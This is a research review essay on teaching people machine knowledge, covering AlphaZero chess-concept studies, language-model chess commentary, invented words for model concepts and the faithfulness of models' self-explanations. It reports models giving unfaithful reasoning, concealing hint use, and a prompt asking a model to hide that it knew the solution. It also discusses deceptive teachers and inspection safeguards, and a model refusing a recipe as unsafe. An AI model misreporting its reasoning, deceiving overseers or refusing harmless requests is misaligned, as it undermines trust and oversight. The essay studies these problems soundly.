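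| Grandmaster | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The last row adds up the individual scores. The fourth player's second test has one puzzle fewer. The paper's gain of 6 percentage points for this player counts the missing puzzle as a failure. If that puzzle is excluded, the gain is 9 points.

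Schut and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. According to the preprint, they limited credit for lucky guesses by marking a right move as wrong if the player gave the wrong reasons for it. However, a player who found a different move that was just as good got no credit, and the preprint shows some flawed puzzles.

### The bishop that retreats

The concept the paper describes most fully involves quiet moves that improve White's pieces and prepare an unusual sacrifice. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, following the usual advice to bring out pieces and control the centre. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5, putting the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, where Black can attack it by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen.

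The only difference is that Black's pawn now stands on h6 instead of h7. This matters three moves later in AlphaZero's main line, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White is better after the trade because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, even though a queen is usually counted as nine points and the two pieces together as six, and White wins nothing back immediately. With the pawn still on h7, the same sacrifice loses.

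A second puzzle for the same concept begins with 21.Qd2, a modest queen move. Several moves later White offers a pawn by pushing it to b4, even though it shields White's king on b1. Players normally keep such pawns back, but here the push opens the position at a bad moment for Black. The grandmaster called the plan "not natural". The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from zero to two out of four.

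The concept that the two puzzles share is hard to identify. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that their descriptions may not capture it. They tried to identify it by measuring how it relates to concepts that already have names. The strongest connections they discuss are to gaining space and recapturing pieces. This fits both puzzles, but it would also fit a great deal of ordinary chess.

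Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues describe one concept that a grandmaster failed to learn. They show AlphaZero pushing a pawn to g4 and then, with 18.a4, another pawn at the opposite edge of the board. A player who sees only these moves has to infer what connects them, and four examples may be too few for that.

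The Lichess post expresses doubt that even the successful cases involve new concepts. Provoking a weakness with a bishop is a familiar idea, and the author thinks people often see such ideas but reject them because they miss a critical later move, which in this puzzle is the capture that gives up the queen. If so, AlphaZero's advantage in this puzzle is calculation, which Schut and colleagues had meant to exclude. The student networks learned to find such moves without calculating, which suggests that calculation isn't the full explanation. But a network may be able to learn a pattern that a person can use only by working out the variations.

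The test can't separate these possibilities because finding AlphaZero's move takes both the idea and the calculation. Kim and colleagues suggest a different test for a superhuman chess concept, in which the learner predicts whether the concept applies in a new position. A grandmaster who could do that but still chose the wrong move would have learned the concept without being able to calculate well enough to use it.

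### How much of the gain was learning

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and describe it as statistically significant. The standard error looks too small. An average of 0.85 over 13 concepts means a total gain of 11 puzzles, and scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The least spread-out results that fit these figures are gains of two puzzles on five concepts, gains of one on three and losses of one on two, which give a standard error of 0.32. The average gain would still be significant with that standard error, with a p-value of about 0.02, but any other results that fit would make the evidence weaker. The calculation also treats the results for the 13 concepts as independent, although they come from only four people.

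With four puzzles before and four after, the result for any single concept is mostly noise. If a player learned nothing and had a 36% chance of solving each puzzle (the average over both tests), the score on a concept would still typically change by more than one puzzle. Among 13 concepts, on average one would go from none correct to at least two by luck alone, so the bishop example is a good illustration of what AlphaZero does but poor evidence that its concept can be taught. For the same reason, a player may have learned a concept even if the score on it stayed flat.

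Chance differences in puzzle difficulty could also explain part of the pattern across players. The player who scored lowest on the first test gained the most, and the one who scored highest gained the least, as expected if some players happened to get a hard first test. The puzzles were allocated randomly, so the second test wasn't systematically easier, but with so few puzzles it could well have been easier by chance.

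The bigger problem is that the study had no control group. After an hour with AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster knows to expect a quiet move that breaks the usual rules. That knowledge would help on the second test even if the player had learned none of the specific concepts. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level always look for non-obvious ideas, so such a hint should affect them less than it would affect others. That is a reasonable point, but knowing what kind of solution to look for makes a puzzle easier for anyone. The experiment on student networks dealt with the same problem by including students who trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A comparable group of players would have addressed it here.

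The researchers also did not test the players later, so nobody knows whether they remembered the concepts or used them in a game. Schut and colleagues say they could not rule out other influences, including uneven puzzle difficulty and overthinking, and that drawing statistical conclusions would require a larger study. They suspect that more time, or a chance to play moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, would have helped the players understand why their own choices failed.

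Even if the players did learn the concepts, AlphaZero may not rely on them. A concept vector separates lines that AlphaZero chose from lines it rejected, but something else in the network that correlates with the vector could have caused the choice. Schut and colleagues list the difficulty of establishing causes as a known limitation of concept-based methods. The sparsity requirement and the student networks make an accidental match less likely but don't rule it out, because a student network could learn from the prototypes to imitate the moves, whatever had produced them.

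Schut and colleagues were more cautious in the journal article than in the preprint. In the 2023 preprint, they wrote that they "show that this is possible", but in the abstract of the 2025 article they called the work a "preliminary human study" and a "proof of concept". Some of that caution is missing from later literature. For example, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) cites the study simply as having found machine-specific concepts that transfer to humans.

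### Attempts to build on the study

No one appears to have published a replication with human players. The puzzles are public, so another team could give them to other players. But AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, and the researchers withheld the players' individual answers for privacy. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that there have still been few attempts to use the knowledge of game-playing AIs to teach people.

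*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) extended the method to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Poupart trained a second network to separate Leela's activity into features and isolate those that differ between chosen and worse lines. Some of the features seemed to correspond to familiar ideas, such as a protected king or a threat by a rook. However, a simple classifier using the features could barely tell chosen lines from worse ones. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was at most 0.58, and guessing would give about 0.5. This is compatible with the results of Schut and colleagues, because they fitted a separate vector to each concept, while Poupart's classifier needed one rule that worked for all positions. The low score does suggest that no single direction in such a network represents good plans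 in general.

A concept vector may capture familiar arrangements of pieces more than the idea behind them. Lomasov and colleagues tested this with Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces before the game, which makes memorised openings useless. They used a network with 270 million parameters that chooses moves without search. It plays standard chess at about 2750 Elo, the level of a top grandmaster, but its Chess960 play is closer to an amateur's.

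Lomasov and colleagues took six human concepts from a standard collection of test positions and had experts pick and label 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. They looked for the concepts in the network with three methods, one of which adapts the concept vectors of Schut and colleagues. The table gives this method's percentage accuracy on each kind of position, using vectors found from standard chess.

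| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83 | 77 |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 85 | 76 |
| Control of the centre | 77 | 73 |
| Knight outposts | 84 | 72 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78 | 71 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 86 | 75 |

Accuracy fell for every concept and with all three methods. The abstract gives the drop as 10–20%, but the results show drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, most below 10. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract understanding.

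That conclusion goes further than the results. The vectors came from standard positions, so they may fail to detect a concept that the network still represents, but slightly differently, when the pieces start elsewhere. Lomasov and colleagues also fitted the methods to Chess960 positions alone, and accuracy was often lower still. They take this as a sign that such positions are harder for the network to interpret, but they had only 240 Chess960 positions, compared with up to 1,500 standard ones, and the smaller dataset alone could explain the result. The smaller drops in accuracy may also be due to chance, since there were only 40 positions per concept.

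Concept vectors are less accurate in unusual positions than in ordinary ones, even for a concept as simple as control of the centre. Schut and colleagues found their vectors in AlphaZero's standard games and tested the grandmasters on more positions of the same kind. A player who solved those puzzles may have learned either a general idea or what to do in positions that resemble the examples.

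## Putting a machine's knowledge into words

A sentence could have told the grandmasters when to copy each of AlphaZero's ideas and when not to. For the bishop puzzle, it might have been "lure the pawn to h6 first, because the queen sacrifice works only if the king is exposed". But good explanations are harder to produce than examples. AlphaZero generates examples just by playing, but it has no language. A language model can write the sentence, but it didn't choose the move, so it has to guess the reason.

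Language models often misstate even what is on the chessboard. Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, split the commentary of six language models into small claims and checked them with chess software. GPT-5.4, which saw only the position and the move, got 22.0% of its checkable claims wrong. To illustrate their method, they use a comment that praises a queen move to e4 because it centralises the queen, attacks a bishop on b4 and prepares to invade along the e-file. The queen is in the centre, but it doesn't attack b4, and a pawn on e5 blocks the file.

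With chess tools, including the engine Stockfish, GPT-5.4's error rate fell to 9.2%. The model still covered only 44% of the ideas human annotators had picked out, about the same as without the tools. Tools helped some other models more, but none covered more than 59%. An engine can confirm that a knight attacks a rook, but a model still has to work out whether that matters. Fluent writing also hides the errors. An earlier scoring method, which uses a language model as the judge, gave 4.9 out of 5 to a commentary in which two of the three main claims were false.

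### Explanations that hold in new positions

A comment can also be true without teaching anything. "Black has a pawn on d6" may describe a real difference between the positions after a good move and a bad one, yet have nothing to do with why the good move is better. Press and Golubev built a test that detects such comments.

Press and Golubev use contrastive explanations, which state what becomes true after one move but not after another. They took 100 positions from master games in which the best move keeps an advantage of about one pawn and a weaker move loses it. Stockfish played on from both moves, producing positive positions, where the advantage survives, and negative positions, where it is gone. They gave a language model four of each, and it proposed motifs, which are short programs that return true or false for any position. A good motif returns true for the positive positions and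 false for the negative ones, including positions the model wasn't shown.

The pawn on d6 could pass this test if it happens to stand there in every continuation of the better move. Press and Golubev therefore added nearby negatives, which follow the better move for a while until the player goes wrong and loses the advantage. These look much like the positives, so a motif built on an irrelevant detail, which Press and Golubev call brittle, is often true of them as well. The generalization score of a motif is the lowest of its accuracies on the three kinds of position, with eight unseen positions of each kind:

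$$\text{score}=\min\big(a_{\text{positive}},\ a_{\text{negative}},\ a_{\text{nearby}}\big)$$

The language model Fable 5 proposed the motif "White's queen is on d1 and Black's is on a5." This was true of all the examples the model had been shown, but also of every nearby negative example, so it scored zero. Such results were typical of direct prompting, where the model simply proposes motifs for the position it is given. Fable 5 averaged 3.1%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of eight models, averaged 17.3%.

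BinProp, the method Press and Golubev propose instead, has the model build a library of motifs before it explains anything. The model writes a motif, and the system runs it on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions to measure

$$\Delta(f)=P(f\text{ true}\mid\text{winning})-P(f\text{ true}\mid\text{losing})$$

For example, the player to move is ahead in material in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, so Δ is 56 percentage points. The system keeps a motif if Δ exceeds one percentage point and the motif isn't redundant. A new motif is redundant if a motif already in the library is also true in more than 70% of the winning positions where the new one is true. In that case, the system keeps the stronger of the two. The model receives the result, including positions where its motif failed, and tries again, for 100 rounds. To explain a particular move, BinProp picks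 the motifs with the highest product of Δ and fit to the eight example positions.

BinProp raised Fable 5's score from 3.1% to 29.6%, the highest of any model. The average gain across the eight models was 15.7 points, with a 95% interval of 13.5 to 17.9. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 4.2 points, and its interval includes zero. The trial-and-error loop may matter less than the library and the check for fit. In shorter runs, three of four models did better when they proposed motifs without feedback. Qwen3.5's score fell from 17.8% to 1.6% when Press and Golubev removed the check for fit and ranked motifs by Δ alone.

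Even 29.6% is low. A program that answered true or false at random for each position would average about 35%, because its accuracy on each of the three kinds of position would be around 50% and the score is the lowest of the three. Real motifs can score lower because positions from the same game resemble each other. A motif tends to be true of nearly all of them or nearly none, so one of its accuracies is close to zero. The score is still useful for comparing motifs, since sets of motifs with higher scores matched Stockfish's choice of the better continuation more often (a correlation of 0.66). But it doesn't show that BinProp can reliably explain why a particular move is good.

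The motifs are also hard to learn from. Many are standard ideas that any club player knows, such as being ahead in material or having both bishops. Others are barely usable by a person. One of Fable 5's motifs, named "Consolidated queenless material lead or dual margin-trump parity edge", is true in several quite different situations. Fable 5 combined several ideas in 19 of its 20 motifs. Such a motif can separate winning from losing positions without giving a player a single idea to look for.

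Press and Golubev say that the score does not measure whether a motif reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. A high score is therefore evidence that an explanation is correct, but not that it is faithful. They also applied BinProp to AlphaGo's move 37 and found three properties that hold after the move but not after three alternatives. These properties describe what the move led to in sample continuations, but don't show that AlphaGo chose it for those reasons.

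The method also worked in Go and shogi, where all eight models improved. In draughts, seven improved, but Fable 5 fell from 35.5% to 24.1%.

### What people prefer and what helps them play

Press and Golubev also asked 15 titled chess players to choose between pairs of explanations, one from direct prompting and one from BinProp. The players didn't know which was which. The last column shows how often they chose the explanation with the higher generalization score.

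| Questions | Choices | Preferred BinProp (95% interval) | Preferred the higher score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 232 | 59.9% (48.5–70.9) | 60.8% (49.8–71.5) |
| At least 75% of players agreed | 133 | 66.9% (49.6–82.8) | 68.4% (51.4–84.0) |
| All players agreed | 71 | 74.6% (48.4–94.7) | 77.5% (52.9–95.2) |

All three intervals for BinProp include 50%, so the players may have had no real preference. The rise to 74.6% on unanimous questions adds little evidence of one, because a rise of about this size would appear anyway. If each player had a 60% chance of preferring BinProp on every question, two players would agree on BinProp 36% of the time and on the alternative 16% of the time, so 69% of their unanimous questions would favour BinProp. With three players, the figure would be 77%.

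Even a clear preference would not have shown that the players learned anything, because they only judged which explanation was better, and nobody tested whether reading it improved their chess. They also read prose that a language model had written from the motifs, whereas the scores are for the underlying programs.

Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, measured how well people play chess puzzles with and without written descriptions. They had Stockfish produce a small tree of moves for a puzzle, with its best move at each turn and up to three strong replies by the opponent. OpenAI's model o3 turned the tree into a written plan. Thirty university students then played puzzles from a chess manual, with either no description, the manual's solution or o3's plan. The score was the chance of winning from the final position, estimated from Stockfish's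 evaluation.

| Description | Opponent plays Stockfish's top reply | Opponent plays whichever of three replies the student handles worst |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| Manual | 0.573 | 0.531 |
| o3's plan | 0.604 | 0.513 |
| Best possible play | 0.722 | 0.722 |

Both kinds of description helped. Students did better with o3's plan when the opponent followed the expected line and slightly better with the manual when the opponent deviated, though with 30 students these differences could be due to chance. When o3 was the player, it did better with its own plan in both conditions. A language model may therefore be a poor stand-in for a human student for choosing between explanations.

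In a separate test on 100 puzzles, Cui and colleagues compared plans with general concepts. o3 scored 0.622 with no help, 0.851 with the raw tree and 0.813 with a plan in words, so putting the strategy into words lost some of it. Keywords for concepts, such as "fork", didn't help (0.611). People usually want general concepts from a teacher, but a concept doesn't tell them which move to play.

The two ways of judging explanations give conflicting results here. When Press and Golubev adapted Cui and colleagues' method to their own test, the plans it produced scored 2.4%, slightly below direct prompting. A plan is specific to one position, so it helps with that puzzle but may be useless in the next. The students had the plan beside them while they played, so they weren't tested on transfer.

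### Turning an engine's analysis into reasoning

Language models can also learn from explanations of engine moves, and researchers have taken this further with models than with people. The usual approach is distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Earlier distillation from chess engines passed on only moves. In March 2026, Tang, Wen and colleagues tried to add the reasoning in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*.

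Stockfish first found the best line for each puzzle. The researchers gave that line to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, along with hints about the tactical theme. The prompt told Gemini to reason towards the move as if it didn't know the answer, and not to mention that it had been given the solution. The researchers then trained a small model with 4 billion parameters on about 39,000 of these texts and had it practise on further puzzles, rewarding it for each correct first move.

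The small model solved 48.1% of 900 test puzzles, while Gemini solved 40.8% without Stockfish's help. In a smaller run with 8,000 training texts, removing the pretence of discovery from the texts lowered accuracy from about 20% to 16.3%.

The training texts can't be faithful to Stockfish, although Tang and colleagues call the resulting explanations faithful. Stockfish found the moves by searching through a huge number of positions, and a model that fails most of these puzzles by itself then wrote a story of how someone might have found them. Practice improved the small model on easier puzzles, but on the hardest it went from 26 correct out of 100 to 22. The researchers suspect that the written reasoning misses the real logic of those puzzles. A drop of four could be chance, but their explanation is plausible, because the model writing the reasoning has to invent more of it when a puzzle is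 hard. The study included no human learners, so nobody knows whether people would learn more from an invented account of finding the solution than from a plain solution.

Another way to avoid guesswork is to connect the language model that writes the explanation to the network that plays the chess. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, built a system called QUEEN, in which a small language model takes the internal activity of a Leela chess network as input. They first trained the connection on questions with checkable answers, such as which pieces attack a square after a given series of moves. QUEEN then improved its own explanations over seven rounds. In each round, it analysed the positions after its candidate moves, combined those analyses into an account of why one move is best, and trained on the result. Its estimated rating rose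 from 1782 to 2697, close to that of the median grandmaster on Lichess and well above GPT-5.6 Sol's 2071.

QUEEN's explanations come from the system that picks the move, which is better than asking an outsider to explain it. Some knowledge is still lost, since the Leela network plays at a near-superhuman level and QUEEN doesn't. The evidence for the explanations is also limited. QUEEN's rating measures its moves, and a system can pick a good move but give a bad reason for it. Language models judged the prose, a method that Hebbar and colleagues found unreliable.

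### New words for unnamed ideas

All of these systems explain moves in words people already have. An idea in M minus H may have no word, and the nearest familiar one may mislead. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines need new words for such ideas. They point out that calling something in a network "sentiment" encourages researchers to assume it matches the human notion, while a new label reminds them that it probably differs.

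Their method is called neologism learning. A language model represents every word as a list of numbers, the word's embedding. The method adds a new word w and adjusts only its embedding, $E_w$:

$$\min_{E_w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\big[\mathcal{L}(x,y_c,y_r)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a request that contains the new word, $y_c$ is a response that shows the concept, and $y_r$ is one that doesn't. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the model becomes more likely to produce $y_c$ and less likely to produce $y_r$. Everything else in the model stays fixed, so the word can only draw on abilities the model already has.

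Hewitt and colleagues had Google's model Gemma write several responses to each request and rate them. They then trained a new word to capture one of Gemma's own concepts, whatever separated the responses it rated highest from those it rated lowest. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma gave an effusive one. When they asked for the opposite, it refused and called the recipe unsafe. Refusals were often the responses Gemma rated lowest, so a person could learn something about its ratings from the new word. The effect was modest, though. On average, Gemma rated the "extremely good" responses 3.8 out of 5 and the "extremely not good" ones 3.2.

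One objection to coining new words is that existing language can describe any concept, though at greater length. Hewitt and colleagues reply that without the word "house" people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and couldn't form words like "houseboat". This is a good argument for names, but as they accept, being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it, and new words don't settle whether an explanation is faithful.

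A second paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), tries to find the meaning of a model's new word by asking the model, Gemma, to describe it. To check a description, the researchers put it into the request in place of the word and tested whether the model behaved the same way. They used seven simple concepts, including flattery, short answers and wrong answers. On average, the new words moved the model's behaviour 92% of the way from its default to the training examples. Longer descriptions, which a second model summarised from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, moved it 83% of the way, and the best single-word synonyms moved it 39%.

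Some descriptions passed this check even though a person would misunderstand them. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word it had learned from single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut the median response of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Similarly, the description for wrong answers called for things like random words, truncated answers and spelling mistakes, and never simply for false answers, yet it worked better than the new word itself.

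The check uses a model as the student, so it can show that a description works for a model but not that a person would understand it. To test that, a person would have to read the description and then predict which new responses fit the concept. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, also found that when the model is asked to explain its word, it sometimes answers with more words it has invented, which then need explaining too.

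Most of the concepts tested so far already have human names. The one closest to a machine's own concept was that of responses to which Gemini, a stronger model than Gemma, would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. With a new word for this concept, Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time, compared with 28% when it was given five examples instead. So a word can convey a hard-to-describe concept from one model to another, but nobody has yet used one to teach a person something new.

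### A teacher that keeps track of its student

When a description fails, the student can at least ask a question, if there is someone to answer it. Kim and colleagues propose a conversational teacher that would allow this, an approach they call agentic interpretability. The model would use its estimate of what the student knows to offer help without waiting for the student to ask the right question, while the student develops an understanding of how the model works.

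Their example is a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It notices that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It introduces a new idea under an invented name, "super_chess_37", sets puzzles aimed at the player's weak points, and answers questions. The grandmasters, by contrast, couldn't ask why their own move was worse.

Such a lesson depends on the teacher's cooperation. A deceptive model would be well placed to mislead its student, because it would know what the student could and couldn't check. Kim and colleagues largely accept this objection. For high-stakes uses, such as looking for hidden goals, they recommend inspecting a model's internals directly. But in June 2025 they argued for going ahead anyway, because most advanced models didn't yet show severe and consistent deception and people should learn what they could while that lasted.

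They also suggest a partial safeguard called "open-model surgery". Researchers would question a model while switching parts of its network off or turning them up, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent with changes the researchers can see. This is only a proposal, and it would work best where researchers already know roughly what the altered part does. For a concept that only the machine has, they may not know what a truthful answer would be.

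Conversations are also hard to study. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) objects that the explanation a person gets depends on the questions they ask, which makes results difficult to reproduce or compare. Kim and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem and suggested that the model write a summary at the end, which others could read and criticise. A summary would make the lesson easier to check, but it could repeat any mistake the model made during the conversation.

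A cooperative model can make such mistakes too, because it may not know why it behaves as it does. Kim and colleagues compare the model to native speakers, who form correct sentences without being able to state the rules of grammar. They hope a student's questions, such as what the model would do in a slightly different case, would help both sides work out the reasons for its behavior. The model's answers to such questions are useful evidence only if they match what it does when the case comes up.

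## Whether a model's explanation describes its own reasoning

Anthropic's language model Claude can add 36 and 59 correctly, but its account of how it does so is wrong. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) examined the activity inside the model and found two routes running in parallel. One estimates the sum and the other works out its last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

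The two routes are enough because the estimate doesn't have to be exact. The digits 6 and 9 show that the sum ends in 5, and 95 is the only such number between 90 and 100, so any estimate in that range is close enough. Other language models may work in a similar way. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and add by manipulating the helix. A point's height on the helix could represent a number's size, and its position around the coil could represent the number's place in a repeating cycle, such as the last digit.

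Anthropic suggests that the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums internally without examples to imitate. If that is right, the problem should be worse for knowledge in M minus H, because people have written no explanations of it and the model could only imitate explanations of something else.

A pupil who believes Claude's account still learns to carry, a method that works, that the pupil can use without Claude, and that anyone can check. The account isn't faithful to how Claude itself adds, but this does no harm when the aim is to teach addition. It would matter to someone who wanted to learn Claude's own method, which is a decent way to do sums in your head, or to decide how far to trust Claude's mental arithmetic. Carrying works for numbers of any length, whereas the parallel routes need an estimate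 within five of the true sum, which presumably gets harder as the numbers grow.

A model's explanation sometimes describes work the model never did. When Claude found the square root of 0.64, researchers could see it computing the square root of 64 along the way, which matched its written steps. But when it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of in its internal activity.

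### Planting a hint

The researchers also gave Claude a hint about the answer. It sometimes worked backward from the hint to find steps that led to it, so a wrong hint could produce a convincing argument for a wrong answer. Tracing this inside a model takes hours even for a short prompt and shows only part of the computation. A quicker test is to add a hint to the prompt, see whether it changes the answer, and check whether the model's explanation mentions it.

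*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed models worked examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on the next question, but gave other reasons for their choice. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

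Such tests only work on models that hints can mislead. If a hint changes 200 of a model's answers and its explanations mention the hint in 50 of those cases, researchers have a usable estimate of 25%. If the hint changes only four answers, they learn almost nothing, however misleading the model's other explanations are. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the vanishing signal problem and points out that hints mislead newer models less and less often. It quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company acknowledged that it lacked "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

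A good result would also be weak evidence that a model can teach faithfully, because a model that admits to following a hint has described one influence on its answer and may have invented the rest of the explanation.

### Using an explanation to predict the model

Mayne and colleagues test the whole explanation instead. Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's answers on new inputs, and a faithful explanation should improve it. Suppose a model reads a patient's details, predicts heart disease and gives the patient's age as the deciding factor. An observer should expect a different answer for a much younger patient with the same other details. If the model gives the same answer, its explanation was misleading.

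The observer makes each prediction twice. The first time, it knows only the model's answer to the original case, and the second time it also has the explanation. Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86, the score is 0.06/0.20 = 0.30, meaning they removed 30% of the observer's errors. The same six-point rise from 0.50 would give a score of only 0.12. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative score means the observer would have done better without the explanations.

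Mayne and colleagues measured this for 18 models from five families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 7,000 pairs of similar cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Three datasets were medical, and the others covered income, bank marketing, employees leaving their jobs, and moral dilemmas in which a car has to hit someone. The two cases in a pair usually differed in only one or two details.

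Explanations raised accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which amounts to gains of 11% to 37%. The average gain was 43% on diabetes but only 6% on the moral dilemmas, and on some datasets some models' explanations did not measurably help. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because a model that answers the same question differently each time is never fully predictable. But even with this randomness, a gain of 78% was possible for one of the Qwen models, and its actual gain was only 36%.

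Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

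Most misleading explanations seem to have had causes other than hidden bias, though that one looks like a case of it. In the income task, they were more common when the person's education or occupation changed, and no more common when race, sex or age did. Mayne and colleagues think the models had trouble putting into words how they used the most relevant facts.

All five observers were language models, so nobody knows whether the explanations would have improved people's predictions. A model may pick up on wording that means nothing to a person, as Gemini did with the machine-only synonym "lack".

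Predicting a model's answers is also different from learning the subject. The observer tries to match the model's answers, mistakes included, so an explanation can score well even if the model is wrong about heart disease. The measure is no use for addition, because an observer who can add will predict nearly all of Claude's answers without an explanation, and Claude's account of carrying predicts the same answers as the method it actually uses.

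### Whether a model knows itself better than an outsider does

An explanation can help an observer even if it reveals nothing about the model. For example, it is useful to read that chest pain during exercise is a warning sign for heart disease, whoever wrote it. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer, and measured the gain again. The table covers the top three models in each family.

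| Model family | Gain with own explanations | Gain with another family's explanations | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1–3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9–2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5–5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6–2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8–3.6) |

The models' own explanations did better in every family, even when the replacements came from stronger models. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to themselves, meaning information about themselves that an outsider can't get from their answers alone. Some of the advantage could come from a model drawing on its earlier reasoning, but the Gemma models don't reason before answering and still had a small advantage.

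But the advantage is small everywhere. The outsiders' explanations produced 88% to 95% of the same gain, so the observers benefited mostly from seeing a reasonable argument for the answer. Any capable model can supply such an argument, whether or not it matches how the original model reached its answer.

To describe a model's internal activity accurately, having similar internals may matter more than being the same model. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained several models to describe activity inside one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and scored each description by how well it predicted when that kind of activity would occur. On activity from ordinary text, Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of itself scored 49.7 out of 100. A related model almost nine times its size scored 33.8, and a model from another company scored 21.1. But Llama-3-8B,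 a slightly older version of the same size, scored 49.3.

Researchers also disagree about whether models can observe their own states at all. An October 2025 paper on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* reported evidence that they can. In one experiment, researchers added a vector representing a concept to a Claude model's internal activity, then asked the model whether anyone had tampered with it. Claude models could tell with some accuracy.

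Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such a model may only be detecting that something is unusual. They added a control in which the prompt pushed a model towards a concept but nobody tampered with its activity. Four openly available models often reported tampering anyway, even when the instructions explained the difference between the two. The researchers could not run this control on the Claude model from the original experiment, because only Anthropic has access to it, so the original finding may still hold for Claude.

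Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activity. They found that simple classifiers did at least as well using only basic information about the input words, even though the task had seemed to require access to the models' activity. When they used labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have got by always guessing the more common label.

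Singh and colleagues set a high standard for introspection. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number crosses a threshold could be very accurate, but they wouldn't count this as introspection, because the program has no representation of its own states as such. A teacher doesn't have to meet this standard, but its explanations do need to describe its method accurately. It might manage that by working out afresh what it would do in similar cases. It does matter for teaching if a model's report about itself comes entirely from the question. For example, a model that had never added anything could have given Claude's explanation about carrying the 1.

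### Whether larger models explain themselves more faithfully

The evidence conflicts on whether more capable models give more faithful explanations, which matters because the most capable models have the most to teach. Mayne and colleagues found that gains rose steadily with size across six Qwen models and tended to rise in the Gemma family, but they saw no clear trend among the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of three earlier studies they cite, one found that faithfulness improved with size, one found that it got worse and one found mixed results.

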